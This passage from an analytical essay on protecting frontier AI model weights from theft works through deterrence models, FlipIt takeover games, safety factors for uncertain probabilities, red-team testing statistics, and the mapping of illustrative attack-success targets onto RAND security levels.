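Only OC5 would be deterred, and only if its operation cost $1 billion. If existing tools and access cut the marginal cost to $100 million, even a 2% chance of success would make the attack worthwhile. The developer could still meet its harm limit without deterring anyone, provided attempts stayed at 5.2 a year. But attackers have a reason to make more attempts when they can expect a return of four or five times the cost.

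If punishment adds a cost K to a failed operation, through sanctions, arrests or the loss of a spy, the attack pays only when s × V > C + (1 − s) × K. With a V of $10 billion, a C of $10 million and a K of $100 million, the defender can deter the attack by holding its chance of success below about 1.1%, instead of the 0.1% required without punishment. This assumes that the defender traces every failure. If it traces only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $10 million and the threshold to about 0.2%.

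Deterrence can also shift theft to another developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. If two companies hold equally useful models, a thief deterred by one can steal from the other. The first company's annual theft probability would fall, but the public would face much the same danger. A regulator who wants to reduce the overall risk would need to set the same minimum security standard for all developers with comparable models.

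### FlipIt and stealthy takeovers

Stackelberg games usually treat an attack as a single event, but a spy inside a computer network may stay for months unnoticed. According to *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016), the laboratory of the security company RSA proposed a model of this situation in 2012, after suffering such an attack. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents the model as a game of "stealthy takeover".

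Two players, an attacker and a defender, compete for control of one resource, such as a secret key. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move, called a flip. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, so the defender may pay to replace a key that no one has stolen, or leave a stolen one in use. Each player wants to control the resource for as much of the time as possible without spending too much on moves.

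In the simplest version, which *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses as the basis for a model of disloyal insiders, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves α times a year and the attacker β times, and the defender moves at least as often, the chance that the attacker moves within any one of the defender's intervals is β/α. The attacker then holds the resource for half the interval on average, so the attacker's share of the time is:

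β/(2α)

An attacker who steals a key four times a year controls it about 17% of the time if the defender replaces it monthly, and about 4% if weekly.

Van Dijk and colleagues found that a defender whose moves cost little can move so often that the opponent drops out. In the periodic game, if a year of control is worth v to the attacker and each takeover costs k, the attacker gives up once α, the defender's number of moves per year, exceeds v/(2k). If v is $100 million and k is $1 million, to take illustrative values, the defender would have to replace the key more than 50 times a year, or about weekly. If existing tools cut k to $100,000, the defender would have to replace it more than 500 times a year, which is practical only if software makes the replacements.

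The defender does worse if the attacker can see each replacement. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) notes that an attacker can easily detect when a key expires, whereas the defender does not know when someone has stolen it. An attacker who stole each new key immediately after it was replaced would hold a working key almost all the time. To make this unprofitable, the defender would have to replace the key twice as often, which is more than 100 times a year in the example. An attacker can also learn a fixed timetable. *QFlip* (2019) reports that the original FlipIt paper included an adaptive "greedy" strategy that dominates against periodic opponents, but that the original paper left open how to design adaptive strategies in general. Random timing at least stops attackers from predicting the next replacement, and compromise checks let the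 defender act when there is evidence of a takeover.

FlipIt needs one important change before it can describe weight theft. Issuing a new key makes a stolen one useless, but a defender cannot take back a copy of the weights. The defender can, however, interrupt the copying. In the earlier illustration, a thief needed eight weeks to transfer the file. If staff rebuild the servers and replace the credentials every two weeks, each of four yearly takeovers lasts one week on average. Assuming that the thief can resume an interrupted transfer, the copy would be complete after two years, which is exactly the exposure period. The requirement is therefore to rebuild and replace more often than every two weeks, with a margin for luck and for more frequent attacks. Replacing keys every week would do little if the thief could transfer the whole file in an afternoon.

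*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, where the attacker needs to control either all of them or just one. If a thief must control both the storage system and the decryption key at the same time to take the weights, and independently controls each for 17% of the time, they control both for only about 3% of the time. But if any of five systems can release the weights, and the thief independently controls each for 4% of the time, they control at least one about 18% of the time.

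### Security games in use

Stackelberg games have a longer record in policing than in computer security. In 2007, Los Angeles airport began using ARMOR, a program that helped police schedule patrols when they had too few officers to watch every terminal at once. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes ARMOR as the first known use of game theory for operational security recommendations. The US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a related system called IRIS, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), and the Transportation Security Administration tested another, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites later systems for Coast Guard patrols and for protecting wildlife.

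It is hard to know how well most of these worked. Internal evaluations led the airport police to keep ARMOR for ten years, but attacks on airports are too rare to show whether it prevented any. Researchers also couldn't run controlled experiments with real terrorists.

Fare evasion on public transport offered a better test because it happens every day. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), TRUSTS, which schedules random patrols by fare inspectors, was the only one of these systems that anyone had truly evaluated in the field. Its schedules did better than competing schedules by a statistically significant margin, even though the people using the competing schedules could improve them with real-time knowledge. In related experiments, defenders also did better when the game allowed for attackers who reason imperfectly, whether novices or security experts played the attacker.

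These results support randomised, game-based schedules for distributing limited protection. They provide little evidence of how much protection would stop an intelligence service, because fare evaders are numerous, risk little and don't spend years preparing. Simulations are not a reliable substitute. *GUARD* (2025) finds that researchers have had limited access to realistic values for the targets, and that games with randomly generated values give the defender an unreasonable advantage. In such games, a defender can do nearly as well as possible with very few resources. A developer that tested its security plan on invented values could wrongly conclude that few resources are enough.

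### Games about AI theft and competition

Researchers have begun to apply this reasoning to AI. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) specifies a game in which the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and tries to send the weights to an accomplice outside. Defence is easier because the weights are large and the server's work is predictable, consisting mostly of matrix multiplication and text. But the server also handles an enormous number of legitimate requests, and the attacker can try to smuggle out a little data in each answer.

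A game like this can produce a security requirement in the form of a limit on hidden data. If a 10-terabyte model sends out 100 gigabytes of answers a day, an attacker who could fill all of them with hidden data would need 100 days to steal the weights. To make the theft take longer than the two-year exposure period, the developer would have to keep hidden data below 14% of the output. The game excludes other routes, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen storage device, and meeting this limit would only push a determined attacker towards them.

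*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft and cyberattacks make it harder for the state leading the race to artificial general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage, which lowers the expected benefit of racing. After this and other adjustments to the payoffs, racing is no longer a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the rival does. The paper calls the argument inconclusive because developers might learn to prevent cyberattacks reliably. It sets no security requirement, but it implies that V, the value of the weights to a state, depends on that state's position in the race. A state that is falling behind may value a rival's model far more than a state that is level with its rival would. Because the risk of theft makes racing less attractive to the leader, better security could make it more attractive.

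The structure of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) could also be useful, although the paper is about software vulnerabilities and the release of AI models, not weight theft. A defender and an adversary each move through a series of stages, taking one action per round, and each action succeeds with a probability that reflects the player's capability. Working backwards from the last round gives the value of the game. An analyst could model a theft this way, with stages for gaining access, finding the weights and copying them. However, both players see everything in the game, which is unrealistic for espionage. Each attempt is also independent of earlier failures, so attackers do not learn from them.

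### Unknown payoffs, secret defences and undeterred attackers

All these models need numbers that the attacker knows better than the defender. In the two-route example, if the insider route were worth 8 to the attacker instead of 5, the 2/3 and 1/3 split would give the attacker an expected payoff of 5.33. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss over all the values the defender considers possible. If the insider route could be worth anything from 5 to 8, that plan puts 56% of the protection on the network and 44% on the insider route, which limits the attacker's expected payoff to 4.44. In return, the defender gives up the chance to hold the attacker to 3.33 if the insider route is worth only 5.

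The defender also has to decide how much to reveal. In the two-route example, the 2/3 and 1/3 split holds the attacker to 3.33 even if the attacker knows nothing about it. This is not true of every game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* includes one in which the best plan against an attacker who can see it is not a stable choice against an attacker who can't. Secret controls may catch a thief, but they cannot deter one who doesn't know about them. In the two-city example, the attacker always attacks if they can't find out in advance whether both attacks would fail. If they can, the probability of any attack drops to 72%. Brown and Cox conclude that revealing credible information about countermeasures can sometimes reduce the threat. A developer might therefore publish an independent tester's overall findings but keep the layout of its defences secret.

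Some attackers will not be deterred at any achievable level of security. A disgruntled employee may not care about the cost, and a government that believes its survival depends on catching up may put V at $1 trillion. If an operation cost $1 billion, deterring that government would require a success probability below 0.1%, 20 times stricter than the OC5 target. If the developer cannot deter an attacker, it has to plan for the number of operations that attacker could mount, much as a design basis threat specifies an attacker's abilities without predicting their choices. If a leading state mounted three OC5 operations a year against this developer, the maximum acceptable success probability for each would be 0.13%, down from 2% for one attempt every five years.

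## Safety factors and upper bounds for uncertain probabilities

Nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows how many operations it will mount against the developer, and most of the other inputs are almost as uncertain. A careful analyst therefore reports a range for the annual theft probability, and the directors must choose which figure in it to compare with their limit.

Suppose the developer in the illustrative case greatly strengthens its security and asks for a new estimate. The analyst's median estimate of the annual theft probability is now 0.5%, with a 5% chance that the probability is above 5%. The limit is still 1%, based on the directors' tolerance for catastrophes.

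### Median, mean and upper bound

The estimate has a median of 0.5% and a 95th percentile of 5%. If the uncertainty is lognormal, like the losses earlier, its spread σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The mean is then 0.5% × exp(σ²/2), or 1.33%.

| Figure compared with the limit (illustrative) | Value | Within 1%? | Highest median that would pass | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Yes | 1% | 1 |
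| Mean | 1.33% | No | 0.38% | 2.7 |
| 90th percentile | 3.0% | No | 0.17% | 6 |
| 95th percentile | 5% | No | 0.1% | 10 |

The safety factor is how many times smaller than the tolerance the analyst's median must be. A developer that has to pass at the 95th percentile must aim for a median of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerance. It could do this by dividing each of its attack-success targets by ten, to 0.005% for OC3, 0.04% for OC4 and 0.2% for OC5.

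The factor of ten comes from this estimate. If the analyst were more certain, with a 95th percentile only three times the median, a factor of three would be enough. If a regulator set one factor for all developers, it would be too strict for those with good evidence and too lenient for those with poor evidence.

The median is the weakest choice because it does not depend on how high the values in the upper half of the range are. Among 1,000 developers with this estimate, about 13 would suffer a theft in a year, and about 11 of those would come from the roughly 310 whose true probability is above 1%. The median would still be 0.5% even if that group were ten times as likely to lose its weights.

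The mean does take account of that group. It is also the probability of a theft next year, given everything the analyst knows, so it's the right figure to multiply by the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1.33 in 10,000, which is above the 1 in 10,000 that the directors accept. For the same reason, the 1% should be a mean, not a median.

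An upper bound, unlike the mean, shows how sure the directors can be that the developer is within the limit. They might want to be very sure because no one can take back a stolen copy, or because experts often give ranges that are too narrow. But an upper bound can also be a less strict test than the mean. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the developer's systems contain a flaw that makes the annual theft probability 50%, and that the probability is otherwise 0.1%. The mean is then 2.1%, which exceeds the limit, but the 95th percentile is only 0.1%, so a developer that checked only the 95th percentile would pass easily and miss the flaw.

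### What other industries compare with their limits

US nuclear regulation uses both means and upper bounds. NRC (1999) explains that the regulator's safety goals allow for uncertainty implicitly, because they apply to the mean estimated risk. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guidance on changes to existing plants, likewise starts by comparing means with guidelines for the frequency of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radiation. Means suit plant-wide totals because an analyst can add the means for individual hazards, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, to get the mean for the whole plant. Adding the 95th percentiles would usually overstate the plant's 95th percentile, since the analyst is unlikely to have underestimated every hazard at once.

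Averaging deals only with uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as the number of attempts a year. The NRC separately treats uncertainty about whether the model is right (for theft, whether attempts succeed independently) and about what it leaves out (perhaps a route to the weights that no one has thought of). To address the first, it asks a plant's operator to repeat the calculation under reasonable alternative assumptions, especially ones that would push the result over the guideline. In the illustrative case, a developer that exactly met its original targets would have an annual theft probability of 1%, but this would rise to 2.6% if OC5 attackers made one attempt a year instead of one every five years. For omissions, one of the NRC's remedies is a stricter guideline, which amounts to a safety factor.

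Regulators use an upper bound when checking reactor fuel against its physical limits. The NRC requires a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the fuel in pressurised-water reactors will avoid a type of boiling in which a film of steam insulates the rods and lets them overheat. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the same two figures in Germany, where the metal around the fuel must stay below 1,200°C if the reactor loses its coolant. The probability refers to the range of conditions that might arise in the accident, and the confidence level accounts for the limited number of simulations engineers can run.

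An upper bound makes sense here because engineers can repeat the simulation, and because the question arises only after something has gone wrong, so the 5% is not a yearly chance of disaster. A developer that copied the figure and required 95% of operations to fail would allow a success probability more than twice the OC5 target and 12 times the OC4 target.

Structural engineers apply a separate safety factor, called a partial factor, to each source of uncertainty. European codes typically multiply a building's own weight by 1.35, multiply variable loads such as crowds by 1.5, and divide the strength of concrete by 1.5. For a floor that weighs 100 tonnes and carries a 50-tonne crowd, the engineer designs for 210 tonnes and assumes that the concrete has two-thirds of its rated strength. The crowd gets a larger factor because engineers can predict the floor's weight more accurately. Fixed factors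 also let engineers design safe buildings without a probabilistic analysis of each one, and the people who write the codes can adjust the factors based on long experience. Nobody has comparable experience of weight theft, so any fixed factor for it would be little more than a guess.

### What failed attacks can prove

A developer could try to narrow the range by hiring a red team, a group of testers who attack its systems as a real thief would. Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability s, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of s at which this chance is just 5%, because a higher s would make an unbroken run of failures even less likely:

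s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up slightly. Ten failed attacks show only that the success probability is below about 26% (the approximation, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%). The next table gives how many failed attacks it would take to demonstrate each of the original targets, and what those attacks would cost if each used the full budget that RAND's scale allows for its class.

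| Attacker class (illustrative) | Target success probability | Failed attacks needed | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0.05% | 5,990 | $6.0 billion |
| OC4 | 0.4% | 748 | $7.5 billion |
| OC5 | 2% | 149 | $149 billion |

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic on their simulations. If 59 runs with randomly chosen conditions all stay below the temperature limit, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such runs would, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that this method tends to overstate the 95th percentile substantially, by about 41% in a test where the true value was known. A bound from a small number of trials can therefore be valid but is often needlessly pessimistic.

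An analyst who used the mean would need fewer tests. If every success probability from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the mean after n failures would be 1/(n + 2), so 48 failed attacks would bring it down to 2%. That number of attacks depends heavily on the analyst's initial beliefs, and 48 OC5 operations are still far more than any developer has the resources to run.

The result also applies only if the tests resemble real attacks. Testers can't legally blackmail an employee or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, and they can't spend ten years getting a spy hired. They also lack the software flaws that a foreign intelligence service has found and kept secret. If there is a 5% chance that a state holds such a flaw and could use it to take the weights, its success probability is at least 5%. Testing without that flaw can't demonstrate the 2% target, however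 many test attacks fail.

The trials are also not independent. A team that attacks 149 times with the same tools learns much less than 149 different teams would. If one attack does succeed, the developer would need 236 attempts in total to demonstrate a 2% upper bound. It would also fix the weakness, so the earlier results would no longer apply to the current system. Red-teaming of AI models' behaviour is far easier to repeat, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that even there the results depend on the testers' skill, and that testers regularly miss failures before release.

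Testing barriers separately can greatly reduce the number of test attacks needed. Suppose a thief has to get into the developer's network and then get past a second barrier around the weights. Testers make ten attempts on the network, and the developer then gives them network access for ten attempts on the second barrier. If all 20 fail, the chance of getting past both is below 2% with 95% confidence, provided the barriers fail independently. The calculation is worthless if they don't, as might happen if one administrator's password opens both. The NRC calls this a common-cause failure and asks operators to check whether a proposed change would introduce a new one. A developer that relied on this method would have to put much of its effort into looking for anything the two barriers share.

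Small exercises can still find weaknesses and rule out very poor security. If the true success probability were 20%, ten attacks would all fail only 11% of the time. But they would all fail 82% of the time if it were 2%, and 98% of the time if it were 0.2%, so ten failures barely help to distinguish a system that meets the OC5 target from one with a tenth of the success probability.

### When caution is multiplied

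One objection to safety margins is that analysts add them at every step until no one knows how large the total is. Suppose an analyst calculates the theft rate by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of getting in and the chance of getting the weights out. If the three are independent and equally uncertain, the 95th percentile of each is 3.8 times its median. A cautious analyst who uses all three 95th percentiles gets a theft probability 54 times the median, or about 27%, when the 95th percentile of the theft probability is actually 5%. The chance that the true figure is above 27% is only about 0.2%, so directors who asked for 95% confidence have unknowingly been given a bound with 99.8% confidence.

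Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem. NRC's *Item C-4* explains that the emergency cooling rules required specific cautious assumptions to cover uncertainties in the data, and that the agency's staff later had to develop a statistical method to determine how much certainty the resulting temperature limit provided. The rules now also allow realistic models if operators quantify the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* notes that NRC guidance treats a 95% probability as high enough.

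Uneven caution also distorts priorities. Analysts tend to study the largest risks closely and use rough, pessimistic figures for the smaller ones. The NRC warns that this can bias the estimated total risk and the apparent importance of each hazard. A developer that did this might spend money defending a minor route to the weights only because nobody had studied it closely.

The remedy is to use realistic ranges for all the inputs, combine them in a simulation and apply one explicit margin to the result. Anyone who disagrees with the margin can then change it. If testers have already shown with 95% confidence that an attack-success probability is below its target, the developer shouldn't add a safety factor of ten for the same uncertainty.

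The simulation can give a wrong answer when one unknown affects several inputs. Suppose two doors have the same model of lock, and the chance that a thief can open it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so an analyst who treats the locks as unrelated puts the chance of opening both at 1%. But the locks are either both good or both bad, so the correct answer is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or 1.81%. In its guidance, the NRC asks analysts to use the same sampled value wherever the same uncertain quantity appears.

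### When no option passes

A large margin can also rule out every option. The forum commenter jbash thought it unrealistic to expect even 80% protection against a top-priority state operation for two years, and a tenfold margin would require 99.8% against each OC5 operation in the illustrative case. If no achievable security passes the test, it can't help the directors tell a good plan from a poor one, and they may ignore it.

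One answer is that "no option passes" may be the correct result, and that the directors should then not train the model. This would be more convincing if the margin covered only error in the estimate, because the tolerance is often already cautious. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths because the regulator is especially averse to large accidents. Directors who set their limit this way would count that aversion twice if they also enlarged the margin because many people might die.

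Koessler and colleagues say that setting the size of the margin means choosing between the risk of stopping an activity that was safe enough and the risk of allowing one that was not. They recommend a larger margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. On that basis, weight theft calls for a larger margin than a fault in a model the developer can withdraw or correct. The European Union's code of practice requires some margin, but the directors still have to decide how large theirs should be.

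When no option meets the limit, the directors can still rank the options by mean annual theft probability. If one plan's mean is 1.3% and another's is 4%, the first is plainly better, and someone with the authority to grant an exception would need to know that.

### Estimates made to fit the limit

A strict limit gives analysts a reason to produce low estimates, and applying it to an upper bound makes this easier in one respect, because they can lower the bound by claiming more certainty. If the analyst in the illustrative case kept the median at 0.5% but lowered the 95th percentile from 5% to 1%, the developer would meet the limit without changing its security. The mean would also fall, to about 0.55%.

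Outsiders can make it harder to understate uncertainty by asking several analysts to estimate separately and treating their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. If three equally qualified analysts put the median at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%, none of them can credibly claim that the 95th percentile is 1%. The developer could also ask the analysts to predict outcomes it can check within months, such as how many staff will fall for a test phishing email or how long defenders will take to notice an intruder. An analyst whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time should have to widen their other ranges.

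These checks require analysts who don't depend on the developer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often choose and pay their "external" assessors, define what they examine, and may be able to veto publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include having a regulator keep a list of assessors and rotate them, paying them from a common fund, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. For weight security, the right to publish would need some limit, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help thieves.

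Increasing scrutiny gradually near a limit also weakens the incentive to lower an estimate just to get under it. The NRC describes the lines between its risk regions as "intentionally blurry", and its review becomes more intensive as a result gets closer to one, so an operator gains little by lowering its estimate from just above a line to just below it. The NRC is stricter when operators approve their own changes. If the estimate exceeds the guideline, the operator cannot approve the change itself and can only submit it to the NRC for review.

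A developer could combine these ideas in a rule with three outcomes. In the illustrative case, with the present degree of uncertainty, a median of 0.1% or less would meet the limit even at the 95th percentile, so the developer could approve the plan itself. With a median between 0.1% and 0.38%, the mean would meet the limit but the 95th percentile would exceed it, and independent reviewers would have to examine the estimate. Above 0.38%, the mean would exceed the limit too, and the developer would have to reduce the risk or ask for an exception. The present median of 0.5% falls in this last group. The developer would still have some reason to push an estimate across either boundary, but the reviewers would see most of the doubtful cases.

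### More information or more controls

Further research reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't make theft less likely unless someone acts on it. The analyst's mean is 1.33% today. A study might change it to 0.3% or 4%, but the probability-weighted average of the possible new means has to be 1.33%. If the analyst expected the study to lower the mean, they should lower it now. A control that cuts every probability in the range by a factor of five would reduce the median to 0.1%, the mean to 0.27% and the 95th percentile to 1%.

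A study is worth buying if its result could change the decision and it costs less than the mistake it might prevent. Suppose this control costs $50 million and a study that would reveal the true theft probability costs $10 million. The true probability has a 69% chance of being below 1%, in which case the developer doesn't need the control. Doing the study first would cost about $25.5 million on average, which is $10 million plus a 31% chance of spending another $50 million. That is roughly half the price of buying the control immediately. The study would be worth up to about $34 million. A real study would be worth less, because it would leave some doubt and the weights would remain exposed while it was carried out.

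An analysis needs more detail the closer its result is to the limit. The NRC accepts a simple pessimistic calculation when a risk is far below its guideline and expects a more detailed analysis as the margin shrinks. If even a pessimistic estimate puts theft through discarded hard drives at 0.001% a year, a thousandth of the limit, the developer can stop studying that route. More research is also pointless when a risk is so far above the limit that no plausible finding would bring it within the limit, as with the developer's original estimate of 21.3%.

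Between these extremes, it matters whether the developer can resolve the uncertainty. A developer can learn in a few weeks how many employees are able to copy the weights, or whether its limits on outgoing traffic work, but it can't learn how many unknown flaws a foreign state has collected. Money spent on that last question would be better spent on controls that work whatever the answer is. The NRC similarly suggests that plant operators can design a change so that the main uncertainties don't affect the decision. For example, a developer that kept an old model's weights only on encrypted, disconnected drives in a vault could protect that copy without knowing how good a state's network attacks were. It would still have to estimate the risk from guards and other insiders, and it could not run the model.

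## Turning a target probability into a security level and a set of controls

Security staff who receive attack success targets of 0.05%, 0.4% and 2% for OC3, OC4 and OC5 still have to choose controls to meet them. RAND's security levels are the obvious starting point because each lists controls, such as encryption, guards and background checks, but the levels do not include attack success probabilities.

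### How RAND sorted controls into levels

RAND began with its list of 38 attack vectors, or kinds of attack. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if several experts testified that it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

The feasibility scores draw on interviews with 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The final scores came from several rounds of comments and in-person workshops. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

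A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. For each vector, RAND assigns the controls to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1. The table applies this rule to six of the vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Lowest level with controls against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
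| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Reading data from leaked signals, such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Under this rule, SL1 has to address ten of the 38 vectors. SL2 adds five, SL3 adds 14 and SL4 adds eight, but SL5 adds only military takeover. The rule therefore explains little of the difference between SL4 and SL5. OC5 attackers mostly use the same vectors as OC4 attackers but are more likely to succeed. Against an average technology company, OC5 attackers have more than an 80% chance of success on 20 of the vectors, compared with nine for OC4 attackers.

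RAND therefore consulted experts repeatedly and adjusted the lists to account for how controls interact and what protection would remain if some failed. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it. SL1 has basics such as access logs and multifactor authentication, and SL2 adds guarded data centres and outside security reviews. The next table gives examples of what the higher levels add.

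| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Access | A software interface that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces | Supervision of everyone with physical access |
| People | An insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors | Protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
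| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Source-code audits of hardware | Only the developer itself or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A target and a number of layers together give a rough limit on how often each layer can let an attacker through. If an attacker has to get past every layer, and the layers fail independently, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of getting past each one. Eight layers would meet the 2% target for OC5 if each let an operation through 61% of the time. Four layers would meet the OC4 target at 25% each, and two would meet the OC3 target at 2.2% each. These limits are easier to test than the overall targets, but they are too high if the layers share a weakness.

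### Why "likely thwart" cannot mean 0.4%

SL4 should "likely thwart most" OC4 operations, a definition that fits both a developer that stops 80% of them and one that stops 99.6%. The target in the illustrative case is a 0.4% chance of success, which the developer would meet exactly by stopping 99.6%. Stopping 80% would leave a 20% chance of success, or 50 times the target. With an average of one attempt a year, the annual chance of theft from OC4 operations alone would then be 18%.

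The feasibility scores are not enough to decide this, because the lowest band includes all three targets and also a 19% chance of success. The scores also assume a victim with only average security, so an analyst would need a second set for a company that already had every SL4 control. RAND's report does not include one.

Each score also combines an attacker's ability with its willingness to act. An expert might give OC4 a low score for an armed break-in because guards would stop it, or because the state would not risk the attempt. The illustrative case already accounts for willingness in the number of attempts, so an analyst who used the scores as success probabilities would count willingness twice.

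Small risks can also add up. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, so the rule requires no SL3 controls against them. Suppose each vector gave an OC3 operation an independent 0.01% chance of getting the weights, which is 2,000 times smaller than the top of the band. An operation that tried all nine would have a 0.09% chance, almost twice the OC3 target.

### Failure probabilities and attacker types in industrial standards

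RAND had to choose whether to tie its security levels to probabilities or to types of attacker. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) illustrate these options. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as a device that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It ties four safety integrity levels to failure probabilities. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems and ties its four main security levels to types of attacker. These levels are also abbreviated SL, but they don't correspond to RAND's.

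| Level | IEC 61508: chance that a rarely used safety function fails when needed | IEC 62443: what the system should resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Intentional attacks with simple means, few resources and generic skills |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and specialist skills |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

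An engineer can choose an IEC 61508 level by division. Suppose pressure in a tank gets too high once every five years, and the plant's owner tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an explosion. The tank's safety valve may then fail at most 0.05% of the times it is needed, which requires level 3. The analyst in the illustrative case calculated the attack-success targets the same way. On the IEC 61508 scale, the targets for OC3, OC4 and OC5 would fall in levels 3, 2 and 1, which are ordinary requirements for industrial equipment.

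This is possible for random failures because engineers can measure how often thousands of similar parts break. The valve is no more likely to fail when an explosion would be especially harmful or when its backup is out of service, but a thief has reason to try harder for a more damaging theft and to wait until a safeguard is down. A program that fails on one input in a billion will rarely fail by chance, so its past failure rate will be low, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time.

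IEC 61508 calculates failure probabilities only for random hardware faults. For design errors, including those in software, it requires more rigorous development and testing methods at higher safety integrity levels. Many of the flaws that hackers exploit are design errors, so the standard would not provide a measured probability for them.

IEC 62443 avoids the problem by describing the attacker, much as a design basis threat does. It also distinguishes between the security level a system's owner needs, the level a product can provide if properly configured, and the level the finished system achieves. A developer could buy hardware capable of high security and still leave a less secure copy of the weights on another server.

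RAND took a similar approach with its benchmarks, which it considers closer to specialised standards such as IEC 62443 than to general frameworks that let each organisation set its own requirements. Under general frameworks, companies can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires, which is a problem when a mistake would harm the public. RAND also warns that a fixed list can distract an organisation from its specific needs, and it does not present its levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

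### Choosing a level in the illustrative case

To choose a security level, the analyst still needs the success probabilities. They could ask experts to imagine 1,000 OC4 operations against a developer with every SL4 control in place and estimate how many would end in theft. They would repeat the question for each combination of attacker and level. Suppose attempts stay at four a year for OC3, one for OC4 and 0.2 for OC5, and the experts' mean estimates are as follows.

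| Security (illustrative) | OC3 success | OC4 success | OC5 success | Thefts a year | Annual theft probability | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.24 | 21.3% | Neither |
| SL3 | 0.05% | 5% | 40% | 0.132 | 12.4% | Neither |
| SL4 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 15% | 0.0358 | 3.5% | 4.1% only |
| SL5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.0054 | 0.5% | 4.1% and 1% |

The developer should choose the lowest level that meets every limit. SL3 meets its own target against OC3 exactly but leaves the total theft rate far too high, because state operations cause more than 98% of the remaining expected thefts. For SL4, the theft rate is (4 × 0.02%) + (1 × 0.5%) + (0.2 × 15%), or 0.0358 thefts a year. That would be low enough if the directors' only limit were their tolerance curve for financial losses, which allows 4.1%. Their limit on catastrophes allows only 1%, so the developer needs SL5.

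SL4 meets the 4.1% limit by a small margin. It would fail if OC5 operations succeeded more than 18% of the time instead of 15%, and no expert could reliably tell those figures apart. If OC5 attackers made one attempt a year instead of one every five years, the annual theft probability would be 14.4% at SL4 and 2.1% at SL5, and SL5 would fail the 1% limit. Even at one attempt every five years, SL5 would fail if its result were a median with the same uncertainty as the analyst's earlier estimate, because the mean would then be about 1.4%.

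The developer might not need every SL5 control. At SL4, OC5 operations account for 84% of the expected thefts. If the developer kept its SL4 defences and added only enough controls to cut OC5's success probability from 15% to 2.1%, it would just meet the 1% limit. RAND's benchmarks permit this kind of adaptation. But choosing which controls to add is hard, because the experts agreed more about what belongs on each list than about which measures matter most.

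The developer also can't count controls it hasn't finished installing. If it needed a year to reach SL3, the two-year theft probability would be 31.1%, compared with 38.1% without any improvement and 23.2% if SL3 were in place from the start. RAND generally recommends making the controls at one level work well before investing in the next. But a developer that needs to climb several levels within a few years may have to start early on slow measures such as new buildings and hardware.

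### Control sets available in 2026

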